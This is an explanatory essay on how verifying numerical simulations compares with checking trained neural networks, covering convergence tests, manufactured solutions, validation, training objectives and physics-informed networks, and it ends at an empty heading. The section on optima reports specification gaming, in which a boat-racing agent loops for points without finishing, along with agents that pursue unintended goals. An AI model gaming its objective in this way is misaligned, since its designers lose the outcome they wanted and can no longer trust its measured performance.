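# Training objectives as the counterpart of governing equations: what checking a trained model can and cannot show

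## What does verifying a simulation mean, and how does training a network differ?

A computer simulation is a program that calculates how a system such as the weather, an aircraft wing or a glacier behaves, usually from equations that scientists already accept as a description of that system. An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting a large set of numbers until its outputs fit a collection of examples. Both turn a description of a situation into a prediction, and scientists now often train a network to stand in for a slow simulation. Someone who runs a simulation can check whether its output solves the equations, but someone who trains a network usually has no equations to check against. The nearest equivalent is the training objective, or loss, which is the function that training is designed to make as small as possible.

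Engineers took several decades to work out the checks for simulations. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed its first committee on the subject in 2001 and needed five years to agree on a first guide (Clementi and Barba, 2020, *Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics*). A later ASME committee took up machine-learning models.

### From an equation to a number

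A simulation's governing equations are the equations it is meant to solve. Usually they are differential equations, which relate the rate at which a quantity changes to its present value. Few of those that matter in practice have a solution that can be written as a formula, and a computer cannot calculate a continuous change at infinitely many instants. So the programmer discretises the equations, dividing time into short steps and space into a grid, and replacing each rate of change with a difference between neighbouring values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised February 2026) notes that, strictly speaking, the computer then only approximates the solution of the original equations, to some acceptable accuracy.

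A simple example is the equation y′ = −y with y(0) = 1, which describes a quantity that shrinks at a rate equal to its own size, as a radioactive sample does in suitable units. Its exact solution is y = e^(−t), so y is 0.3679 at t = 1. Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme, treats the rate of change as constant over each short step of length h. Each new value is the old value plus h times the rate. Since the rate here is minus the old value, the new value is (1 − h) times the old one. Ten steps of 0.1 give 0.9^10, or 0.3487, and twenty steps of 0.05 give 0.95^20, or 0.3585.

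Both answers are too low, by 0.0192 and 0.0094. Halving the step roughly halved the error, as it should in theory. The true rate of change varies slightly within each step, and ignoring this variation produces an error proportional to h². Reaching t = 1 takes 1/h steps, so the accumulated error is proportional to h² × 1/h = h. For this equation, the constant works out to about 0.184, giving predicted errors of 0.0184 and 0.0092 for the two step sizes.

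### Checking the program

The halving of the error is better evidence that the program is correct than the closeness of either answer. Suppose the programmer had mistyped the equation as y′ = −0.99y. The table shows what each program would produce at t = 1 and its error relative to the exact value, 0.3679.

| Step h | Correct program | Error | Mistyped program | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3487 | 0.0192 | 0.3526 | 0.0153 |
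| 0.05 | 0.3585 | 0.0094 | 0.3623 | 0.0056 |
| 0.025 | 0.3632 | 0.0046 | 0.3670 | 0.0009 |
| 0.0125 | 0.3656 | 0.0023 | 0.3693 | 0.0014 (too high) |

At every step size shown, the faulty program's answer is closer to the true value than the correct program's, because its typing mistake happens to offset part of the error from the coarse steps. Anyone who judged by a single run would keep the wrong program. Comparing the errors down the column reveals the mistake. The correct program's error falls by a factor of 2.04, then 2.02, then 2.01. The faulty program's error falls by a factor of 2.7, then 6, and then its answer overshoots the true value and approaches 0.3716, the solution of a different equation.

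This is code verification: checking that a program correctly carries out the intended numerical method for the intended equations. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, ranks four ways of doing it by rigour. An expert's opinion that the output looks right is the weakest. Measuring the error against a known solution is better, and checking that the error shrinks as the steps get finer is better again. The most demanding test asks whether the error shrinks at the rate that theory gives for the method. If two runs have step sizes in the ratio r and the coarse and fine errors are E₂ and E₁, the observed order of accuracy is

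p = ln(E₂/E₁) / ln r.

Euler's method should have p = 1. The first two runs give 1.03 for the correct program and 1.45 for the mistyped one. Roy recommends this test as the standard for acceptance because it is the hardest to pass, and therefore the most sensitive to mistakes. A program with a bug can come close to the right answer by luck, but its error is much less likely to shrink at the expected rate over several step sizes.

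This test needs the exact answer, and people write simulations mostly for equations whose exact answer nobody has. The method of manufactured solutions avoids this problem by working backwards. The tester invents a solution, substitutes it into the governing equation, and finds the extra term needed to make the equation hold. For y′ = −y, suppose the tester picks y = 2 + sin t. Then y′ + y equals 2 + sin t + cos t rather than zero, so the invented curve exactly solves the altered problem y′ = −y + (2 + sin t + cos t) with y(0) = 2. The tester adds that term to the program, runs it to t = 1, and checks whether it recovers 2 + sin 1 = 2.8415. Euler steps of 0.1 give 2.8584, an error of 0.0169, and steps of 0.05 give 2.8499, an error of 0.0084, so halving the step again roughly halves the error. The invented problem need not describe anything physical. Since substituting a curve into an equation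 is far easier than solving the equation, the method works even for systems that nobody can solve exactly.

Engineers rely on it heavily. *Code-Verification Techniques for Particle-in-Cell Simulations with Direct Simulation Monte Carlo Collisions* (Freno, McDoniel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to plasma simulations, in which thousands of computational particles collide at random. The random collisions make the error harder to measure. Freno and colleagues therefore ran the collision routine many times at each step, averaged the outcomes, and derived the expected convergence rate for each source of error, including sampling noise. They then tried the procedure on programs with and without coding errors. Training a neural network also involves chance, but randomness alone does not rule out this kind of check if someone can derive how the error should behave.

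The method can find any coding mistake that changes the order of accuracy. Salari and Knupp showed this with blind tests in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, which also revealed kinds of mistake that the method cannot expose. Roy adds that it generally misses faults that only make a program slow or fragile. It also cannot detect a wrong equation. If the tester had believed that the law was y′ = −0.99y and derived the extra term from that, the mistyped program would have passed perfectly.

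*spectroxide* (Baker, Liu and Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a program that computes small distortions in the spectrum of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Claude Code, an AI assistant supervised by physicists, wrote all of the program's roughly 12,000 lines and more than 950 automated tests. Nobody had to trust the assistant, because the governing equation was already published and the team could test the program against it with convergence studies, manufactured solutions and known limiting cases. Even so, the physicists caught errors that had passed all the automated tests, including numerical factors with the wrong dimensions.

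### Checking one answer

A correct program can still give a poor answer if someone runs it with steps that are too coarse. *Solution verification* means estimating the numerical error in a particular run. ASME's teaching module *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025) distinguishes it from code verification, where the engineer can evaluate the error against a reference solution. In solution verification the exact answer is unknown, so the engineer can only estimate the error. The Stanford entry separates the two slightly differently, by whether a program carries out its algorithm and whether the algorithm's output comes near the true solution. Engineers verify a code more or less once for each set of options, but they have to repeat solution verification for every run that differs much from earlier ones.

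*Integrating Slides, Mathematics, and Simulation in One Page* (2026) describes interactive teaching pages for engineering students, one of which shows the difference between an error in the code and an error caused by too long a step. The page solves an equation with a fourth-order method, for which halving the step should divide the error by 2⁴ = 16. The measured ratios were 16.3 and 16.2, so the code is sound. With the step set to 0.6 seconds, the same page still failed its accuracy check, with an error of 1.12 per cent, because the step was too long.

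Richardson extrapolation estimates an error without using the exact answer, which is possible only because theory supplies the convergence rate. In the Euler example, the two computed values, 0.3487 and 0.3585, differ by 0.0098. If halving the step halves the error, the error left in the finer run is about as large as that improvement, so roughly 0.0098. The exact value is 0.3679, so the actual error is 0.0094. Adding the estimate to the finer result gives 0.3683, which is much closer to the exact value than either run.

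### Checking the equations against the world

None of this touches the question of whether y′ = −y describes the sample on the laboratory bench. That is the business of validation: checking that the governing equations represent the real system well enough for the purpose at hand. Clementi and Barba repeat a slogan from the field: "verification is solving the equations right, and validation is solving the right equations". One of the principles they take from ASME's first guide is that verification comes first, and the reason is easy to see from the table above, where a coding mistake and a coarse step partly cancelled. If a simulation disagrees with an experiment, or agrees with it, an engineer who has not measured the numerical error cannot tell what the result says about the equations. (Some philosophers deny that the two activities separate so cleanly.)

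They applied all three checks to their own program, which calculates how tiny particles absorb and scatter light. An exact formula exists for a silver sphere in a constant electric field, so they compared the program's results with it on successively finer grids and found that they agreed. No formula exists for the same sphere with a protein molecule nearby, so they estimated the error by Richardson extrapolation. Validation took much longer to arrange because it needed laboratory measurements. When they found some, for pillars of silicon carbide, the program matched the main resonance and two others but did not match several minor ones, so validation came down to judging whether three matches were enough.

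The best-known criticism of this vocabulary came from the earth sciences, where governments were using simulations to decide, for example, whether nuclear waste would stay contained at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) wrote in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that "verification and validation of numerical models of natural systems is impossible". They take verifying something to mean establishing that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system such as logic or mathematics. A groundwater model is never closed, because it needs values for the permeability of rock that nobody has measured everywhere. Since several different models can reproduce the same well readings, and two errors can cancel and leave a good fit, a match with observation supports a model but doesn't prove it.

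Much of this argument is compatible with the engineers' practice. Oreskes and colleagues grant that the mathematical parts of a model may be verifiable, and a convergence study concerns only those. Engineers who call a model valid for a stated purpose also aren't claiming that it is true. The objection to the words themselves is harder to dismiss. "Verified" and "validated" are affirmative terms, Oreskes and colleagues argue, which encourage a modeller to claim success and discourage anyone else from looking further. The US Department of Energy, for example, defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". They would have called a comparison with an exact solution "bench-marking" and graded a model's fit as good, fair or poor. They also cite a review of five studies that compared earlier groundwater forecasts with what later happened. None of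 the models had predicted accurately, and several had been fitted to records too short to cover the range of natural conditions. In passing, they extend their conclusion to many models in artificial intelligence.

### Training a network

*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) calls simulation deductive, because it derives equations from physical laws, and machine learning inductive, because it learns relationships from data. The paper compares the two using the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. The simulation starts with equations for the flow of ice, divides the glacier into a grid, and solves for the velocity at each point. The network starts with a set of solved cases, each pairing an ice thickness and a friction at the glacier's bed with the resulting velocity. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network until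 its velocities are close to those in the set.

Some notation makes this exact. Let f be the model, a function that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). Let D be the training distribution: the range of situations from which the training examples come, and the frequency of each. An example is a pair (x, y), where y is the output that the designers want for x. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) scores the gap between the model's output and the wanted one, very often as the squared difference. The quantity that training is meant to make small is the average of that score over D:

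L_D(f) = the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over pairs (x, y) from D.

D usually contains more situations than anyone could list, so training instead minimises the average loss on a finite sample from D, the training data.

The model's adjustable numbers are its weights, which are usually set by gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. For example, suppose the model has to fit the decay curve from before, with the equation now hidden. The model is a straight line, f(t) = a + bt, with both weights starting at zero, and the training data are three points on the curve, 1 at t = 0, 0.6065 at t = 0.5 and 0.3679 at t = 1. The loss, here the average squared error, starts at 0.501. One step of gradient descent, moving each weight by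 a tenth of the loss's slope for that weight, sets a to 0.132 and b to 0.045 and lowers the loss to 0.332. After many more steps the weights settle at a = 0.974 and b = −0.632, with a loss of 0.0013, the lowest any straight line can reach on those three points.

Training a neural network works the same way on a larger scale, with a more flexible function in place of the line. The network multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple curved function, and feeds the outputs into another layer of the same kind. A large network has billions of weights. Computing the loss on all the training data at every step would take too long, so the usual procedure, *stochastic gradient descent*, estimates the slope from a small random batch each time. The final weights depend partly on the random starting values and the order of the batches.

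A low training loss might only mean that the model has memorised its examples. To check, practitioners set some examples aside before training and compute the loss on them afterwards. Because training never used these test data, the average loss on them is a fair estimate of L_D(f). For the fitted line, test points at t = 0.25 and t = 0.75 give an average squared error of 0.0011, about the same as on the training points, so the line also roughly fits the curve between its examples.

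In 1994, hydrologists similarly tuned a groundwater model on half of their records, compared it with the other half, and called the second step "verification". Oreskes and colleagues thought the name highly misleading, partly because modellers who got a poor match usually tuned the model again, so the second half of the records was also used for fitting. The same thing happens in machine learning whenever a team keeps adjusting a network until its test score improves. Even a test set that was never used for tuning estimates the loss only on D.

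A test score also can't be checked against a known convergence rate, as the Euler errors could. A test loss of 0.0011 is a single measurement, like one row of the table. Jakeman and colleagues point out that for most neural networks no theorem gives the rate at which the error should fall as the data or the network grows, and that in practice the error often stops falling. They judge that test scores are insufficient by themselves, although they are currently the standard way to verify a solution in scientific machine learning.

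### Correct arithmetic, unknown answer

A finished network consists only of multiplications, additions and a few simple functions, all open to inspection, but a person could not work through billions of them. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, call a computation epistemically opaque to someone who cannot access and survey every step that justifies its result, and they regard most computational science as opaque to humans in this sense. A second computer could still repeat the whole calculation, and for the straight line anyone can. At t = 0.25 the line's output is 0.974 − 0.632 × 0.25 = 0.816. The arithmetic is correct, but the decay curve's value at that point is 0.779.

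Correct arithmetic is only part of what supports a simulation's answer. The equation fixes a single curve, a theorem bounds the distance between that curve and the Euler values, and the arithmetic produces those values. An engineer who has checked each part therefore has grounds for trusting an answer that nobody knew beforehand. The trained line lacks this support. Its weights define f, so repeating the calculation confirms only that the computer evaluated f as defined. Someone who has the equation can test the line at any t by adding its slope to its value and seeing how far the sum is from zero. At t = 0.25 the sum is 0.184, so the line doesn't satisfy the equation there. This test isn't available to someone who has only the three examples, whose only evidence for the line's answer of 0.816 is a low average loss at other points.

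## Which part of a learned model stands where the equations stood?

The equation y′ = −y played four roles in simulating the decay curve. People wrote it down before any computing began. Together with the starting value y(0) = 1, it determined the correct output at every t. Euler's method solved it approximately, and theory gave an estimate of the error. The straight line fitted to three points on the same curve had no governing equation, so something else would have to fill these roles.

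There are five plausible candidates, though none does all four of the equations' jobs. They are the model's own arithmetic, the training data, the unknown process that produced the data, the training objective, and, for the large language models behind chatbots, the documents in which companies describe how a model should behave.

| | Written beforehand? | Fixes the correct output? | Does the computation approximate it? | Can anyone estimate the error? |
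|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing equations | Yes | Yes, with starting values | Yes | Yes |
| Network's arithmetic | Only its layout | No | No, it is the result | Only rounding error |
| Training data | Collected beforehand | Only for recorded inputs | Yes, for recorded inputs | For recorded inputs |
| Process behind the data | Usually not | Sometimes | That is the hope | On average, from test data |
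| Behaviour documents | Yes | In outline | Only indirectly | From graded samples |
| Training objective | Yes | It ranks models, with ties | Yes | Sometimes |

### Arithmetic, data and the process behind them

On paper, a network's arithmetic looks the most like an equation. Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, use the example of a tiny network that computes "exclusive or", a function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and equals 0 otherwise. One set of weights that works gives the formula

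y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Inputs of 1 and 1 give 2 − 2 = 0, as they should. If training had ended with 1.5 in place of the second 2, the same inputs would give 0.5. The altered formula would describe the altered network perfectly, and we could tell that the output was wrong only from the definition of "exclusive or". Since the arithmetic is what we are checking, it can't also be the standard.

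Programs called verifiers can prove that a neural network's calculations meet a standard, but people have to supply the standard. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the oldest test case, a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. From five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft, it picks one of five pieces of advice. The engineers who designed the system wrote nine conditions for it. One forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A verifier either finds an input that breaks the condition or proves that none exists, and such a proof is much stronger evidence than a test on a sample of inputs. The conditions are as exact as any equation, but they rule out certain bad answers and don't determine the right one. For example, a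 network that always advised a sharp left turn would satisfy the condition about oncoming aircraft.

Some people treat the training data themselves as the specification. For "exclusive or" this works, because there are only four possible inputs and a table of four rows lists them all. It fails for the decay curve. Every curve in the family

y = e^(−t) + k · t(t − 0.5)(t − 1)

passes through the three training points, whatever the value of k, because the added term is zero at t = 0, 0.5 and 1. With k = 100 the curve reaches 5.47 at t = 0.25, where the true value is 0.779. The data contain nothing to choose between them.

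Image classifiers have the same problem. Designers want a small change in a picture to cause only a small change in the output, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a network cannot learn this from data alone, because the requirement concerns pictures outside the data set. The usual workaround is to apply the requirement to a small region around each training picture. These regions are a substitute for a precise mathematical definition of the pictures the network will be given, which nobody has.

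Cordeiro and colleagues represent the process that produced the data as an unknown function that the network approximates. If people could write that function down, they would have much less reason to train a network. The glacier network is an exception because its data came from a simulation, and anyone willing to wait can run that simulation to get the velocities for a new case.

Knowing the process behind the data doesn't always help, because it may not be what the designers wanted to reproduce. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon trained it on the résumés of people it had already hired, and the model learned to mark down résumés that contained words such as "women's". The model had learned a real feature of Amazon's past hiring, but the designers had wanted to know which applicants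 were strong.

### Documents that describe intended behaviour

Companies that train large language models now publish long descriptions of how the models should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. The current version dates from 29 October 2026 and groups its guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and treats it as the final authority on how they should behave.

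People wrote both documents and anyone can read them, but neither fixes an output the way y′ = −y does. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a reader should be able to answer a realistic prompt in a way that another reader would recognise as clearly inside or outside the rules, with some judgement calls at the margins. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October version with its predecessor and complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so readers learn little from them about the difficult cases.

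The documents also affect the computation only indirectly. The Model Spec, which OpenAI calls "an interface, not an implementation", describes the behaviour wanted but leaves out the training recipe. Anthropic's constitution has a more direct role in training, because Claude uses it to write practice conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later models on the results. But the training procedure works on scores computed from examples, so the constitution affects the weights only through the examples and rankings that people or models derive from it. Anthropic asks readers to keep in mind the "gap between intention and reality".

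A developer can estimate how far a model departs from such a document. OpenAI built a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, and reported compliance scores in the mid-to-high 80s for the later models of its GPT-5 generation. Those scores are averages over chosen cases, like the test loss of the straight line, and no theorem relates them to the model's compliance in untested cases.

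### The training objective

The training objective combines the data with a rule for scoring misfits, and it fills more of the equation's roles than any other candidate. People write it down before training begins. Gradient descent is a numerical method for making it small, much as Euler's method is a numerical method for solving y′ = −y, so the finished model is an approximate solution in a fairly literal sense. For a simple model, the remaining error is known exactly. After one step of gradient descent, the straight line's loss was 0.331 above the lowest that any line can reach. For a large network, there is generally no formula for the lowest possible loss. The objective is weakest at specifying the correct output, because it only ranks whole models by their average score and may rank many of them equal.

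The comparison is closer than it may look, because many governing equations are minimisation problems in another form. Take an elastic band one unit long, with its left end fixed and its right end pulled out by one unit. Let u(x) be the distance moved by the point that started at x, so that u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. In suitable units the energy stored in the band is

E(u) = ∫₀¹ u′(x)² dx,

and the band settles into the shape with the least energy. To find that shape, suppose that u is the answer and change it slightly to u + εv, where ε is a small number and v is any smooth function that is zero at both ends, so that the ends stay where they are. The energy becomes

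E(u + εv) = E(u) + 2ε ∫₀¹ u′v′ dx + ε² ∫₀¹ v′² dx.

The middle integral must be zero for every v, because otherwise a small ε of the right sign would lower the energy and u would not be the minimum. Integration by parts turns the integral into −∫₀¹ u″v dx, which is zero for every v only if u″ = 0. This is the band's governing equation, and with the given ends its solution is u = x, an even stretch with energy 1. The uneven stretch u = x² has the same ends but a slope of 2x, so its energy is ∫₀¹ 4x² dx = 4/3.

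Gradient descent can find the answer too. Suppose the trial shape is u = x + c · x(1 − x), where c is the one adjustable weight and starts at −1, which gives u = x². The energy of the trial shape is 1 + c²/3, so its slope with respect to c is 2c/3. Subtracting a tenth of that slope from c at each step lowers the energy from 1.333 to 1.290 after one step and to 1.0003 after fifty. This is the same procedure that fitted a straight line to data, used here to solve a differential equation. The finite element method, a standard way of simulating structures, often uses the same principle of minimizing energy, with far more weights.

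For the band, the objective does all four jobs. If a trial shape differs from the true one by v, its energy exceeds the minimum of 1 by exactly ∫₀¹ v′² dx, so a shape with energy close to 1 must be close to u = x. Some equations, such as y′ = −y, have no natural energy to minimise. An engineer can still recast them as minimisation problems by squaring the amount by which a candidate curve fails to satisfy the equation, and researchers train some networks on that quantity.

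### What a loss does not describe

The main difficulty for the comparison is that the band's energy is a fact about the band, while a loss is a rule for scoring answers. Squared error is the same formula whether the data are radioactive samples, glacier velocities or house prices. Changing the rule can change the best answer even when nothing in the world has changed. Suppose a bus arrived on time on four days and ten minutes late on the fifth, and a model has to give one number for its delay. The best answer is the mean, 2 minutes, if the rule is average squared error, and the median, 0, if it is average absolute error. An experiment could show that a sample does not obey y′ = −y, but no experiment could show that squared error is untrue, only that it was a poor choice for someone's purpose.

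The training objective replaces the equation as the problem the computer is set, but it does not explain how the system works. The objective does include data, which carry information about the world. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising squared error gives the mean outcome for each input, which is a fact about the system rather than the scoring. But the objective covers only the situations in its data. The equation y′ = −y relates the rate of change to the present value, so an engineer can start from y(0) = 5, or run on to t = 10, without measuring anything new.

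Boge and Grünke draw a similar contrast when they ask why each kind of program is hard to understand. They argue that a simulation implements a model physicists already had, whereas a learning algorithm extracts information from data largely without one. Their example of a simulation is the software of ATLAS, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. It models proton collisions and then follows the resulting particles through the detector. The full simulation can involve about a million lines of code, too many for one person to review.

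Boge and Grünke call this opacity induced by complexity, and think physicists overcome much of it by dividing the work. Each part of the code derives from a physics model that people could study before they programmed it. The roughly 250,000 lines specific to ATLAS simulations come with about 70,000 lines of commentary, and automated tests check the components separately and together. Because the code can be compared with a model, these tests help show whether the programmers implemented the model as they intended.

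Large networks, too, are hard to follow because they are complex, but Boge and Grünke identify a further opacity that comes from how they learn. People write the rule for updating the weights, and a computer applies it, perhaps over tens of thousands of passes through the data. The final weights contain no record of these updates. Testing the network can justify trust in its answers, but it doesn't show how training extracted the information. This opacity depends on human limits, since Laplace's demon, an imaginary being with unlimited powers of calculation, could follow every update.

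The demon may be unable to calculate which physics is responsible for the network's success. Boge and Grünke call this model-opacity and illustrate it with work by Chang and colleagues, who trained a network to distinguish simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical heavy particle from ordinary collisions. When Chang and colleagues reweighted the data so that mass no longer separated the two groups, the network did no better than guessing. For a second version of the particle, it still did better than guessing until they also removed a variable related to the angles at which the products flew out. So the network had relied on mass for the first version, and on both mass and angle for the second.

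But Chang and colleagues knew which variables to try because they had generated the data from a known model. For data from unknown physics, Boge and Grünke see no algorithm that leads from the network's output to the underlying mechanism, and they speculate that this kind of opacity is fundamental. They also admit that such opacity is older than machine learning. Balmer found a formula for a series of spectral lines in 1885, and physicists could not explain it until the early quantum theory.

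### An optimum and the intended solution

The word "specification" can refer to a wish, to what someone wrote down, or to what a system does. In 2018 safety researchers at Google's DeepMind named these the ideal, design and revealed specifications. Rudner and Toner explain them with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is what the designers want, which is for the mug to reach its new place within a certain time without anything breaking. The design specification is the objective they give the robot, perhaps a formula that encourages it to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or misplacing the mug. The revealed specification is the robot's observed behaviour.

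In *AI and safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Alexander (2018) remarked that a gap between the ideal and the revealed specification is not peculiar to machine learning or even to software. The elastic band has its own version of the three: the real band, the equation u″ = 0 and the computed curve. An engineer can measure the real band, which the curve is supposed to match. The ideal specification for the mug, however, is what the designers want, and they may never have worked that out for every case. OpenAI similarly says that what counts as "helpful and safe" for a chatbot depends on context and value judgements, and that intelligence alone does not settle the trade-offs. The Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are best understood as attempts to write part of the ideal specification down.

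These distinctions show that the phrase "training found the intended optimum" combines two claims. The first, about the computation, is that training found an optimum, which is any model that scores as well as possible on the objective. The second, about the designers' wishes, is that this optimum is the function or goal they had in mind. The first claim can be true when the second is false, and this happens in two ways.

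Sometimes the intended solution is not an optimum of the training objective. Rudner and Toner mention a program that learned to play a boat-racing video game by reinforcement learning, which trains a program to maximise a reward, in this case points. The program earned more points by looping endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly catching fire, than it would have by finishing the race. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this specification gaming, meaning behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, and compare it to a student copying homework to get the right answers. Better optimisation would have made the program collect points in the harbour more effectively without leading it to finish the race.

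In other cases the intended solution is an optimum, but so are many other models. Every curve in the family with the added term k · t(t − 0.5)(t − 1) has a training loss of exactly zero, and only k = 0 gives the decay curve. A fourth data point at t = 0.25 would rule out every curve in that family except the decay curve, but another family, with an extra factor of (t − 0.25), would fit all four points. Ties like these are one reason a model can go wrong even when its objective is sound. DeepMind (2022) demonstrated such failures with agents that competently pursued the wrong goal. Similarly, OpenAI says its models depart from the Model Spec partly because a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

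Equations can have several solutions too. Without a starting value, y′ = −y has the solution Ce^(−t) for every number C. The engineer picks one by adding y(0) = 1, a condition that anyone can read and dispute. When a training objective has several optima, the designers have usually written no such condition. The one they get depends on the kind of model they chose and on details of the training procedure.

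## What happens when the loss function contains the equations?

A physics-informed neural network is trained with a loss that measures how far its output is from satisfying a known differential equation, along with the starting and boundary conditions that pick out one solution. This should be the most favorable case for comparing training objectives to governing equations, because the objective contains the equation itself.

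Take y′ = −y with y(0) = 1 again. The network receives a time t and returns a number u(t). The programmer chooses some times between 0 and 1, called collocation points. At each of them the software differentiates the network's formula to get u′(t), then calculates the residual r(t) = u′(t) + u(t), which is zero wherever the curve satisfies the equation. The loss is

L = (u(0) − 1)² + the average of r(t)² over the collocation points.

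Problems that involve space need additional loss terms for the boundary conditions. Training needs no measured or simulated values of the curve except its starting value.

The quadratic u = 1 + at + bt² can stand in for the network. It equals 1 at t = 0 whatever the weights a and b are. With collocation points at t = 0, 0.5 and 1, the loss is lowest, at 0.0014, when a = −0.966 and b = 0.318. Between t = 0 and t = 1, this curve stays within 0.019 of the true solution.

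Langer (2026), in *The Ill-Posed Foundations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Their Finite-Difference Variants*, notes that these networks need no grid, can handle equations in many dimensions, and can combine an equation with measurements to estimate an unknown coefficient. On common benchmark problems, though, they are still no more accurate than the finite element method and need no less computation.

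A loss of this kind also has a known minimum. Langer proves that if the equation has a solution, some sufficiently wide network has a loss of exactly zero at the collocation points. The final training loss therefore shows how far the network is from the minimum loss, which an ordinary training loss usually does not.

### From a small residual to a small error

What matters to an engineer is the error, z(t) = u(t) − y(t), and the loss contains only the residual. To connect them, write the network's curve as u′ = −u + r and subtract y′ = −y. This leaves an equation for the error:

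z′ = −z + r.

The term −z shrinks any existing error while r adds new error. If the start is exact and the residual never exceeds 0.001 in size, solving for z gives an error of at most 0.001 × (1 − e^(−t)). This limit is 0.00063 at t = 1, and the error stays below 0.001 for as long as the residual stays within its limit. For the quadratic, the largest residual between 0 and 1 is 0.052, so its error there cannot exceed 0.033. The actual maximum is 0.019.

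For the equation y′ = 10y, the error instead obeys z′ = 10z + r, so the larger the error, the faster it can grow. The same residual of 0.001 now permits an error of 0.001 × (e^10 − 1)/10, or about 2.2, at t = 1. If y starts at 1, this hardly matters, because the true value at t = 1 is about 22,026. But if y starts at 0, the true solution stays at 0. The curve u = 0.0001 × (e^(10t) − 1) also starts at 0 and has a residual of exactly 0.001 everywhere, yet it reaches about 2.2 at t = 1.

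A low loss guarantees a small error only when the equation is *stable*, meaning that small violations of it lead to small changes in the solution. Simulations also depend on stability. For example, Euler's method loses accuracy on y′ = 10y because an error made in one step grows in every later step.

De Ryck and Mishra (2024), in *Numerical analysis of physics-informed neural networks and related models*, put the requirement in a general form. They look for constants C and α such that

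error ≤ C × (size of the residual)^α,

where the size of the residual is the square root of its average square over the whole region. For the error at t = 1 in the two examples, α is 1 and C can be calculated. It is 0.66 for y′ = −y and about 4,900 for y′ = 10y. De Ryck and Mishra stress that the answer depends mainly on the equation and much less on the kind of model. A better network architecture can't rescue an unstable equation.

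Given such constants, they divide what remains into three parts. The network may be too small to represent a good solution, the loss at the collocation points may differ from the loss over the whole region, and the optimiser may stop before it reaches the best weights. If the errors from all three are small, so is the total error. Even then, some equations need more than a residual. The equations for shock waves, for example, can have several solutions from the same starting state, so the loss must also include an entropy condition, an extra inequality that mathematicians use to select the physical solution.

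Stability also depends on how the loss adds up the residuals. If the residual is 1 on a thousandth of the interval and 0 elsewhere, its average square is only 0.001. For y′ = −y, such a residual barely changes the solution. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, studied Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations, which describe the best achievable result in a control problem, such as steering a vehicle with the least fuel. They proved that for a wide class of these equations, a small average square does not guarantee a small error in the solution. The guarantee requires averaging a sufficiently high power of the residual, which gives more weight to the worst points. They therefore recommend penalising the largest residual, and developed a method for doing so.

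### Between the collocation points

The bound for y′ = −y assumed a small residual throughout the interval, but the loss checks it at only a few points. Consider the curves

u = e^(−t) + k · t²(t − 0.5)²(t − 1)².

The added term has zero value and zero slope at t = 0, 0.5 and 1, so if those are the collocation points, every one of these curves has a loss of exactly zero. With k = 1,000, the curve reaches 2.98 at t = 0.25, where the true value is 0.78.

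Langer proves that this happens in general. For any finite set of collocation points, and for networks with no limit on their width, a loss that has a minimiser has infinitely many. The proof constructs a network that is zero at every collocation point, along with all the derivatives that appear in the equation. Adding any multiple of this network to a minimiser gives another minimiser. Since the multiple can be arbitrarily large, some minimisers are arbitrarily far from the true solution. Different networks can therefore still tie for the lowest loss when the loss contains the equation.

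The theorem shows that bad networks exist, but doesn't show that training finds them. They are also easy to catch by checking the residual at extra points, as with the straight line earlier. At t = 0.25, for example, the curve with k = 1,000 has a residual of −3.66. A tester can check thousands of such points or add them to the training.

The number of points needed depends on the number of dimensions and the network's smoothness. According to De Ryck and Mishra, the error of the midpoint rule, which places points at the centres of equal cells, is proportional to N^(−2/d) for N points in d dimensions. Cutting that error to a quarter takes twice as many points in one dimension and 1,024 times as many in ten. The constant of proportionality grows with the curvature of the squared residual, so a network that oscillates between the points needs more of them.

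One variant brings back the checks that engineers use for simulations. Its loss replaces exact derivatives with differences between the network's values at neighbouring grid points. For y′ = −y with steps of 0.1, the loss squares (u(t + 0.1) − u(t))/0.1 + u(t), where u is the network's output. Setting this expression to zero at every step gives Euler's method, so any network that starts at 1 and has zero loss must return 0.3487 at t = 1. Langer shows more generally that if the discretised equation has only one solution, every zero-loss network agrees with it at the grid points, although the networks may still differ between them. An engineer could then halve the grid spacing and check whether the error at the grid points shrinks at the rate that theory predicts.

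### When training stops short

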